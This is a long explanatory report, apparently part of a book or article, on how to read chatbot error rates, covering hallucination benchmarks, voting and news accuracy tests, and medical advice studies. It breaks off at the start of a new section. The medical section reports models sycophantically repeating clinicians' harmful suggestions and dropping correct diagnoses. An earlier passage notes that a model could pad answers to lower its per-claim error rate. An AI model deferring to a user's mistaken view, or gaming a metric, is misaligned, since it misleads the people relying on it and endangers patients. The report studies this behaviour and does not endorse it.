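Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score, but its hallucination rate is far higher than that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is 4%. Argon is not among the top three entries for net score, the lowest of which is 64, so its accuracy can't be higher than about 66%. The table assumes an accuracy of 60% for illustration. It also includes an imaginary model that refuses every question, and Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the highest net score when the benchmark launched in 2025. In the last column, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points instead of 1.

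| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if 60% right | 60% | 1.6% | 38.4% | 4% | 58 | 55 |
| A model that always refuses | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 | −58 |

Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly, and Argon is much better at declining to answer when it doesn't have the right answer. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon is better if a wrong answer does three times as much harm, provided its accuracy is at least about 50%. Argon is probably the better choice for a lawyer looking up a filing deadline, and Fable 5.2 for somebody collecting ideas to check later.

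Maximizing the net score can even lead to a high hallucination rate. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it answers ten questions with 60% confidence and gets six right, its net score rises by two points, but the four wrong answers raise its hallucination rate.

The hallucination rate can also rise as a model improves. Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 31% of the questions wrongly in 2025, against 12% for Fable 5.2, yet Opus had the lower hallucination rate, at 49%. The two models' results come from different versions of the benchmark, but the October 2026 version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer challenged models. Fable 5.2 misses far fewer questions, and those it still misses are likely to be unusually hard, including many on which it is confident and mistaken.

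LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 8%. Going by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it can hardly store many expert-level facts and presumably declines to answer nearly every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that when the benchmark launched, a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 on net score.

AA-Omniscience is good for comparing models' unaided knowledge and their ability to recognise its limits. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the questions. Across 86 models, average net scores on the published and private questions differ by only 0.2 points, so the models don't seem to have simply memorised the published ones. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead people in daily use, because its questions were difficult for leading models, most people ask easier ones, and many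 chatbots can search the web.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A quiz answer contains one claim, but a chatbot's reply to an ordinary question may contain twenty. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So about 64% of such replies contain at least one error, although only 5% of the claims are false. The table shows the share of replies with no error for other lengths and levels of accuracy.

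| Chance that each claim is true | 1 claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

For 95% of twenty-claim answers to be free of errors, each claim would need to be about 99.7% reliable.

In practice, errors are not independent. A model that mistakes one person for another of the same name will get the birthplace, employer and publications wrong together. Suppose each answer contains 20 claims and 5% of all claims are false. The false claims could fill one answer in twenty, leaving 95% of answers free of errors, or there could be one in every answer, leaving none free of errors. An error rate per claim therefore can't be converted into a rate per answer without knowing how the errors cluster.

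Readers can be misled if they confuse the error rate per answer with the error rate per claim. A rate per answer makes long, detailed replies look bad, even when the extra claims are as reliable as the rest. A rate per claim can hide a serious error among many trivial truths. A model could lower its error rate per claim by adding ten safe statements to every answer, without removing any false ones.

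### OpenAI's own figures

AI companies hold records of real conversations, so they can measure errors in ordinary use better than outsiders can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and measures how often the answer contains any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI found that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models spend little time reasoning.

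The hallucination rates in OpenAI's announcement of Astra changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked the changes through archived copies of the page. Astra's rate was 4.2% early on the afternoon of September 3, 2% by 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the next evening. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. The temporary figures made Sol's rate nearly five times Astra's, up from about three times.

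OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the 4.2% error rate much more reliable. A variation of a few points would hardly matter for a score of 80%, but it is about as large as this error rate.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. This omission is serious because, without that number, readers can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% reflects more than chance. With 200 conversations, a measured rate of 4.2% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 8%. With 10,000, the range would be about 3.8% to 4.6%.

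OpenAI warns that the conversations in this test are especially prone to hallucination, so error rates on them should be much higher than in normal use. If the 4.2% comes from this test, as seems likely, Astra's error rate in ordinary conversations should be lower. But the test includes only errors that users noticed and flagged, so it leaves out the false answers that everybody believed, which are the most likely to cause harm. It also somewhat favours newer models, because every case is one in which an older model failed.

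OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a method that avoids some of these problems. The company took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used an automated judge to label the results. Because the sample comes from normal traffic, the method can estimate how common a behaviour will be after release. OpenAI reports that the rate of fabricated facts is "very low", but says its judge is less precise for this category than for others. The judge also works from the model's written reasoning, so it is probably better at catching deliberate fabrications than mistakes. If OpenAI checked the claims in such a sample against outside sources and published the number of conversations, the result would be closer than any quiz score to an error rate for ordinary use.

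### Questions about voting

Voting rules make a good test because official sources give clear answers and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a study done before the November 2026 midterm elections. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews.

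In October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story. In 5.9% of answers, the error was serious enough to mislead someone, for instance about a deadline, the day of the vote or a required step. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

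Error rates varied widely around this average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. The researchers concluded that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On AA-Omniscience, by contrast, a Claude model leads. The two tests measure different abilities, since a model can know a great deal and still give last year's deadline if it doesn't look up the current one.

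Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of NPR's findings, while Microsoft, which makes Copilot, gave a general statement. A change to how a chatbot searches could alter the ranking of the companies within weeks.

The 5.9% is more useful than the headline figure because it is a fairly direct estimate of the chance that an answer contains a consequential error. That chance is the factor p in the model of expected harm, which the earlier example assumed was 0.04%. But the 5.9% applies to only one kind of question, and it depends on the researchers' judgment of which errors could mislead. It also doesn't measure how many people lost a vote. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that only 8% of US voters in a late-October Pew Research Center survey had used a chatbot to look up election information.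 Some of them presumably checked the answer elsewhere.

Wilkins's article also shows how easily failures to answer can be reported as errors. It describes a Washington Post test of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48% of the time, which the article calls a "nearly 48-percent error rate". When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. If they named one in only 52% of cases, they gave a false district in about 11% of all cases. The 48% measures how often they gave no district. That is a real fault in a voter guide, but voters given no district know to look elsewhere, unlike those given the wrong one.

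Counting only false statements misses errors of omission. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that two models' error rates had dropped to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. Answers also linked to the state's election website, the study's most important measure of usefulness to voters, less than 40% of the time.

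Forum AI found a much higher figure when it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care and foreign affairs. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Human experts judged more than 12,500 responses in all, according to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts. The 36% is a rate per answer, and each additional claim in an answer is another chance for an error. If a typical answer had twenty independent claims, the rate would reach 36% with only about 2% of claims false. Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure is not an error rate because it combines false statements with matters of judgement.

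### News and viral claims

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), by Mirac Suzgun and James Zou, reports the largest recent test of chatbots on news. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's reports by six regional BBC services and put them to six chatbots. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 (about 12%) were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0%.

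Accuracy was lower in Hindi, at 79.3%, than in the other five services, which ranged from 88.9% to 91.3%. Suzgun and Zou attribute the gap to search, since the models read Hindi well but often failed to find the Hindi article and used an English source on the same subject. Across all languages, more than 70% of errors occurred because the model either found nothing relevant or answered from a different source. When a model found the right source, it nearly always answered correctly.

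Some of these errors may not be false statements. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. The chatbot answered 10%, based on an industry website that gave 10 to 12%. The study counts this as wrong because it treats the BBC article as correct, but the example doesn't show which source is right. Answers from a different source account for about a third of all the errors, so the share of answers that were false could be noticeably lower than 12%.

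Other features of the design make chatbots look better than they would in normal use. The test gave them a list of possible answers, which real users don't do. When the researchers asked for free-form replies instead, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points, which would bring even the best systems down to roughly 79%. BBC News is also easier to find than most outlets, although companies that obey its restrictions on automated copying are at a disadvantage. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while 28.5% of Grok 4's responses did.

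Accuracy fell furthest when the question itself contained a mistake. Over four days, Suzgun and Zou changed one detail in each of the US and Canadian questions, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% now scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). The models that noticed more of the false details did not always answer more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but chose the right answer only 55% of the time, while Grok 4 noticed 59% and answered more questions correctly. Gemini's warnings would often help a user more than its score suggests, because someone who learns that the question contains a mistake can ask again.

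The researchers put an error into every question, so a test of this kind shows what can happen but not how often it does. If one real question in ten contained such an error, a model that correctly answers 95% of sound questions and 19% of faulty ones would be right about 87% of the time.

In a 2025 study, the BBC and other public broadcasters in 18 countries tested chatbots in 14 languages and found problems in about 45% of responses, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*. Many of these problems concerned sources. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 76% of Gemini's responses had significant issues, and that 72% misattributed something or gave no source. A missing source makes an answer harder to check but doesn't make it false, so the 45% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots misstate the news, although people still cite it as proof that they do so nearly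 half the time.

In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". Few studies of chatbots compare them with search engines.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in five months when it tested chatbots on fake images and false claims that its staff were already investigating. Grok and ChatGPT accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, while Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Some of the errors remained when Full Fact asked again after publishing articles on these claims, so publishing a correction doesn't reliably stop chatbots from repeating an error.

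OpenAI and Google objected to the trial, and some of the models were older versions that Full Fact reached through a programming interface rather than the consumer apps. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate a rate from the 39 errors. The trial shows which mistakes current systems can make on material that had already fooled many people, but not whether those mistakes are common.

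### Asking the same question every day

Most testers ask each question once, but the same chatbot may answer correctly one day and incorrectly the next. If it gives a wrong answer one day in ten, asking once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as asylum support, and staff scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

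Chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the sensitive subjects, but they sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An answer based on England's rules is correct for most people in the UK, because most live in England, but wrong for a user in Scotland. A grader who doesn't know where the user lives could easily mark it correct.

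Ten weeks of daily answers give good evidence about how stable a chatbot is, but 22 questions are far too few to estimate how often it is wrong in general. Asking the same questions more times does not fix this, because a different set could give quite a different result.

### Questions from real chatbot users

Dewey Square Group and Full Fact chose subjects that matter to the public, whereas Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, collected 3,077 requests for information that people had typed into chatbots. They took the requests from four sets of real conversations and classified them by hand, separating factual questions, such as whether lithium batteries in e-cigarettes can explode, from analytical ones that call for judgement or advice.

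Three models answered the factual questions, with and without web search. An automated fact-checker called Loki split each answer into claims, picked those worth checking, searched Google for evidence and assessed whether it supported each claim. The table shows average factuality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |
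| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

Only Gemini improved by a statistically significant amount when it could search, and Claude's score fell slightly. Ceron and colleagues had not expected this. It fits with the news study, though, because a search helps only if it turns up the right page, and most errors in that study came from finding the wrong source or none.

A score of 0.89 presumably means that 89% of the checked claims held up, so roughly one in nine did not. If errors were independent, an answer with ten such claims would be error-free only about 31% of the time. That seems too pessimistic for questions that are mostly easier than those in AA-Omniscience, and the checker may be part of the explanation. Loki can fail to find evidence for a true claim or misjudge the evidence it finds, and its verdicts came from GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from the same company as one of the three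 tested. Differences of a few hundredths between models are therefore weak evidence that one is more truthful than another. Having people check a sample of the claims would show how much of the 11% comes from errors by the models rather than by the checker.

WildSEEK's questions are closer to what people ask than those in the other tests, but they date from 2023 to 2025 and are all in English. The factuality scores also leave out the analytical questions, which make up 62% of the collection. A question such as whether to take out a loan has no single correct answer to compare a reply with, but the reply may still contain false claims about interest rates and fees.

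## What harm can AI medical advice do?

In the most detailed test of AI medical advice, the worst system gave advice that could have led to severe harm in 24.6% of cases, and the best in 2.9%. Most of the danger came from what the advice left out. These figures are estimates of what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan. Nobody has measured how many patients AI advice has actually injured. Harm is still easier to assess in medicine than in voting rules or the news, because doctors can rate how badly each mistake might hurt a patient.

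### The NOHARM benchmark

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 4,356 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent electronically to specialists. They changed enough details that nobody could identify the patients. For each case, specialists also picked ten changes that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, which produced 1,000 variants.

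The answer key lists 4,249 actions, good and bad, that a doctor might plausibly take across the cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting a certain antibiotic. Three board-certified physicians independently rated each action on a scale of 1 to 9. A doctor should take an action rated 7 or more, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating, 1 or 9.

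In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues cite Gemini's plan as an example of a weaker response.

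A language model grades each system's advice by matching it to the key. This grading model agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another. Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four tools built for clinicians, which search medical literature before answering. The table shows some of the results from the July 2026 version of the paper, as reproduced in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026).

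| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | 2.9% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the variants of a case tend to succeed or fail together. The test therefore has roughly the statistical power of 100 cases, and a rate of 9% is uncertain by about four or five percentage points either way. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences among the four clinical tools. The gap between those tools and the general models is more reliable, since it persisted under every form of instruction the researchers tried. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models' results and made the clinical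 tools' slightly worse, so part of the clinical tools' advantage probably comes from giving thorough advice by default.

More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, which are hard to catch because an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

The last row of the table shows the result of recommending nothing at all, which can only cause errors of omission. The 37% in that row must therefore be the cases with at least one action that all three physicians considered severely harmful to omit. If all of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it missed a critical action in about a quarter of those cases (8.9 ÷ 37). The same calculation gives two thirds for Llama 4 Maverick. Both figures are upper limits, because some of the errors were harmful recommendations.

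### Why potential harm is not injury

No patient received any of this advice. The physicians rated what might happen if someone took a bad action or failed to take a necessary one, and many patients would not be harmed even then. Wu and colleagues say the rates describe the selected cases and are not rates of real clinical events.

The cases are also harder than most medical questions. Each began with a doctor who wanted a specialist's opinion, and the reviewers looked for clinically significant cases. The grading is strict too, because the grader often records an omission when a plan implies a step without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. However, requiring three physicians to agree that an error was severe lowers the reported rate.

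In the first section's model of expected harm, NOHARM estimates p, the chance of a consequential error, for difficult consultations. It doesn't estimate q, the chance that somebody acts on the error without catching it or, for an omission, that nobody supplies the missing step. If doctors supplied nine in ten missing steps, a 9% rate of potentially severe errors would fall to 0.9%, and only some of those errors would injure anyone. But a generalist who asks for help because the case is unfamiliar is the least likely to notice a missing step, so nine in ten may be too high.

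### What doctors did with the advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians in general practice areas such as family, internal and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything. The same grader scored their plans against the same key, giving more weight to errors that could have worse consequences.

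Access to AI modestly improved the plans in both groups that allowed it, but assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason is that they often didn't use the assistant. Only 72 of the 101 physicians sent it a message, and they did so in 222 of the 404 cases where AI was allowed. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case.

The chat records also contain many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 that physicians left out of their plans. If the physicians had added every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own advice, because each contained good recommendations that the other lacked.

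This is fairly good evidence that AI can help doctors with hard consultations, because the study randomly chose which cases each doctor did with AI. The comparison with AI working alone is less reliable, because the score rewards long, explicit plans, which a model produces in seconds and a doctor may see no reason to write out. The instructions asked the doctors to be complete, but they had less reason to be thorough with six practice cases than with a real patient. A plan that scores better may also make no difference to the patient's health, which the study did not measure.

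### When the doctor's own mistake steers the model

Doctors often tell an AI assistant what they already suspect. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the answer, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study ran eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model worked first from the case record alone, then from the record plus a clinician's notes and an instruction to carry out its own analysis anyway.

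When an expert's notes included the correct diagnosis, models listed it more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain is just copying. When the notes were misleading, leaving out the correct diagnosis and proposing poor next steps, models listed the correct diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 points. The effect varied widely between models, and the table shows four of them. The last two columns give the share of the clinician's harmful suggestions that each model repeated.

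| Model | Change in listing the correct diagnosis | Severely harmful steps repeated | Potentially fatal steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | between −1.7 and −4.4 points | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 points | 31.1% | 11.1% |

The figures in the last two columns look worse than they are, partly because Lopez and colleagues ran every case 20 times and counted a harmful step as repeated even if it appeared in only a few runs. Across all the models, 32.1% of potentially fatal steps appeared in at least one run, but only 5.3% appeared in more than half. Some of the harmful steps would also have appeared without any prompting from the clinician. Gemini 3 Pro repeated almost a third of the severely harmful steps at least once, yet seeing the notes raised its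 overlap with the clinician's harmful suggestions by at most about half a percentage point.

Still, the weaker models offer little protection against a doctor's mistake. In a further test, GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis every time a simulated clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement is therefore almost no evidence that a doctor's diagnosis is correct. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. It abandoned a correct diagnosis in only 6% to 7% of cases, and it accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time.

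This is close to the sycophancy described earlier, though the clinician in these tests doesn't have to ask for agreement. If the clinician just mentions a plan, the model can repeat it as its own conclusion. When the notes began with a statement that the clinician was not confident, the three models tested recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses, but the statement did much less to stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Lopez and colleagues also suggest that doctors using easily swayed models ask for the model's opinion before giving their own.

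These tests used scripts in place of real clinicians, and models from 2025 or earlier. The effect probably runs in the same direction for newer models, but its size may differ.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Patients lack the medical training to check advice, and they have to work out for themselves which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people manage this. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others had listed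 the relevant conditions.

Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who used their usual methods, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants using the models, which works out to a rate of no more than about 48%.

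Information was lost both in what participants told the models and in what they took from the replies. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out details needed to identify the condition, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The table shows how much less often the models named a relevant condition when they depended on what a participant told them.

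| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers less than half as often. Conversations mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which only 34% were correct, so users had to choose among them. They did little better than chance, as 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

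The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Choosing the right level of care usually matters more for a patient's safety than naming the illness. The chatbot groups and the control group did equally well at this, with about 43% of all answers correct. People generally underestimated how urgent the situation was, whether or not they used a chatbot. The study therefore gives no evidence that chatbots made people's decisions about care better or worse. Working alone, the models chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases.

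Participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better, or panic and describe them worse. The models are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests but doubt that this will necessarily help real users. Their results partly support that doubt. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with a model, and when another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

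### Tests of newer chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of it, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published that February. They wrote 60 patient scenarios and varied the circumstances to get 960 responses, then compared the urgency the chatbot recommended with three physicians' judgement. The chatbot rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It also rated 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent.

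Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the missed emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for which the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The chatbot did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes.

The 52% may depend a good deal on the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated the test on six leading models, changing one element of the format at a time. For the four scenarios behind the headline result, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and 50% when they could reply freely. The rate fell to 21% when they had to pick a letter after the same natural description. Every free reply that underrated the urgency still recommended care the same day, and most of these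 replies gave provisional plans that depended on the patient's next message.

A same-day appointment can be too late for someone about to stop breathing, but recommending one is very different from telling the person to stay at home. Four scenarios are too few to show how often current chatbots miss emergencies. The retest mainly shows that a single percentage from such a study is a poor guide to the risk.

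Neither test involved members of the public, so neither shows whether people now use chatbots any better than they did in 2024. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registration from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, may lead to a closer comparison. It describes a completed randomised trial in which laypeople used either a chatbot or an internet search to assess common diseases. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, finds a similar lack of real-world evidence in research on doctors. Leading models match or beat clinicians on some reasoning tasks, but most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and doesn't establish that the models are safe or effective in real care.

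If patients leave out important symptoms, the chatbot could ask about them, as a doctor would. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested an assistant designed to do this. In its final study, people brought their own health questions to both this assistant and an ordinary one, then said which they preferred. This comparison can show whether people will tolerate the questions, but it would take a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues to show whether they end up choosing the right care.

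### The bromide poisoning

Documented injuries are rarer than the test results might suggest. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by doctors who treated the patient, describes the best-known one. The patient, a 60-year-old man, came to the emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He stayed for three weeks and recovered.

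The man had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide was once common in sedatives, but too much of it causes psychosis and other symptoms. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

The poisoning and its cause are well established, but ChatGPT's role is less so. The man said he had consulted it and read that bromide could replace chloride. His doctors never saw the conversation, but they think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. It said that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

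If the man got a similar answer, everything in it may have been true, because bromide does replace chloride for some purposes. The fault would be an error of omission, like most of the severe errors in NOHARM. The man had studied nutrition at college and designed the experiment himself, and he might have found the same idea through a search engine. Still, a pharmacist or doctor would almost certainly have asked what the substitute was for. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

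A single case can show that this kind of injury is possible, but not how common it is. The doctors learned that ChatGPT was involved only because the patient got well enough to tell them. Published cases probably also underrepresent false reassurance, because it is harder to trace.

### Harm compared with what?

Whether AI medical advice does more harm than good depends on what people would have done without it. Doctors in the NOHARM study could use a search engine and reference works instead, and AI did better. Members of the public in the study by Bean and colleagues had much the same alternatives, and AI did no better. People who can't get care at all may have no alternative. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health research organisation KFF, found that about one in five people who use AI for health give cost or lack of access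 as a major reason.

Every AI system scored better in NOHARM than the 37% for doing nothing, but that comparison assumes a doctor who can carry out the plan. Patients with no access to care can't order a scan or prescribe themselves an antibiotic, however good the advice. They can decide whether to seek help urgently, but the tests of chatbots are least reassuring on that decision.

Some people also skip medical care because of AI advice. In a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, West Health (2026) and Gallup found that one in four, or about 66 million people, had used AI for health information or advice. Most used it alongside a doctor, but Gallup reports that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. Gallup estimates that this is 14 million adults, but it must be using a different base, because 14%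 of 66 million is only about 9 million.

Either way, many of those visits were probably unnecessary, and skipping them saved time and money. The survey doesn't show which visits would have caught something serious. The same limitation applies to KFF's finding, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, that 42% of people using AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow people who skipped a visit and compare their health with that of similar people who went.

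Distrusting the advice also does harm, which the formula for expected harm leaves out. Suppose over 1,000 consultations an assistant suggests 100 useful steps the doctor would have missed and 20 harmful ones the doctor would not otherwise have taken. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways of responding. The last two columns show the harm prevented minus the harm done, first if a harmful step does as much damage as a useful one prevents, and then if it does five times as much.

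| How the doctor responds | Useful steps taken | Harmful steps taken | Net benefit, equal damage | Net benefit, five times the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Rejects 80% of harmful steps and 30% of useful ones | 70 | 4 | 66 | 50 |

If a harmful step does as much damage as a useful one prevents, the careful doctor does worse than the one who accepts everything, because the careful doctor misses 30 useful steps and avoids only 16 harmful ones. The physicians in the NOHARM study seem to have been in a similar position, since their plans would have scored better if they had included all of the assistant's suggestions. In this example, screening is better once a harmful step does about twice as much damage as a useful one prevents.

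## Do people notice when an AI is wrong?

People often don't notice when an AI is wrong. In experiments published in 2026, an AI adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, unless participants learned the correct answers along the way. Warnings and similar measures have helped only modestly, and some also led people to reject good advice.

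### Doubting, checking and acting

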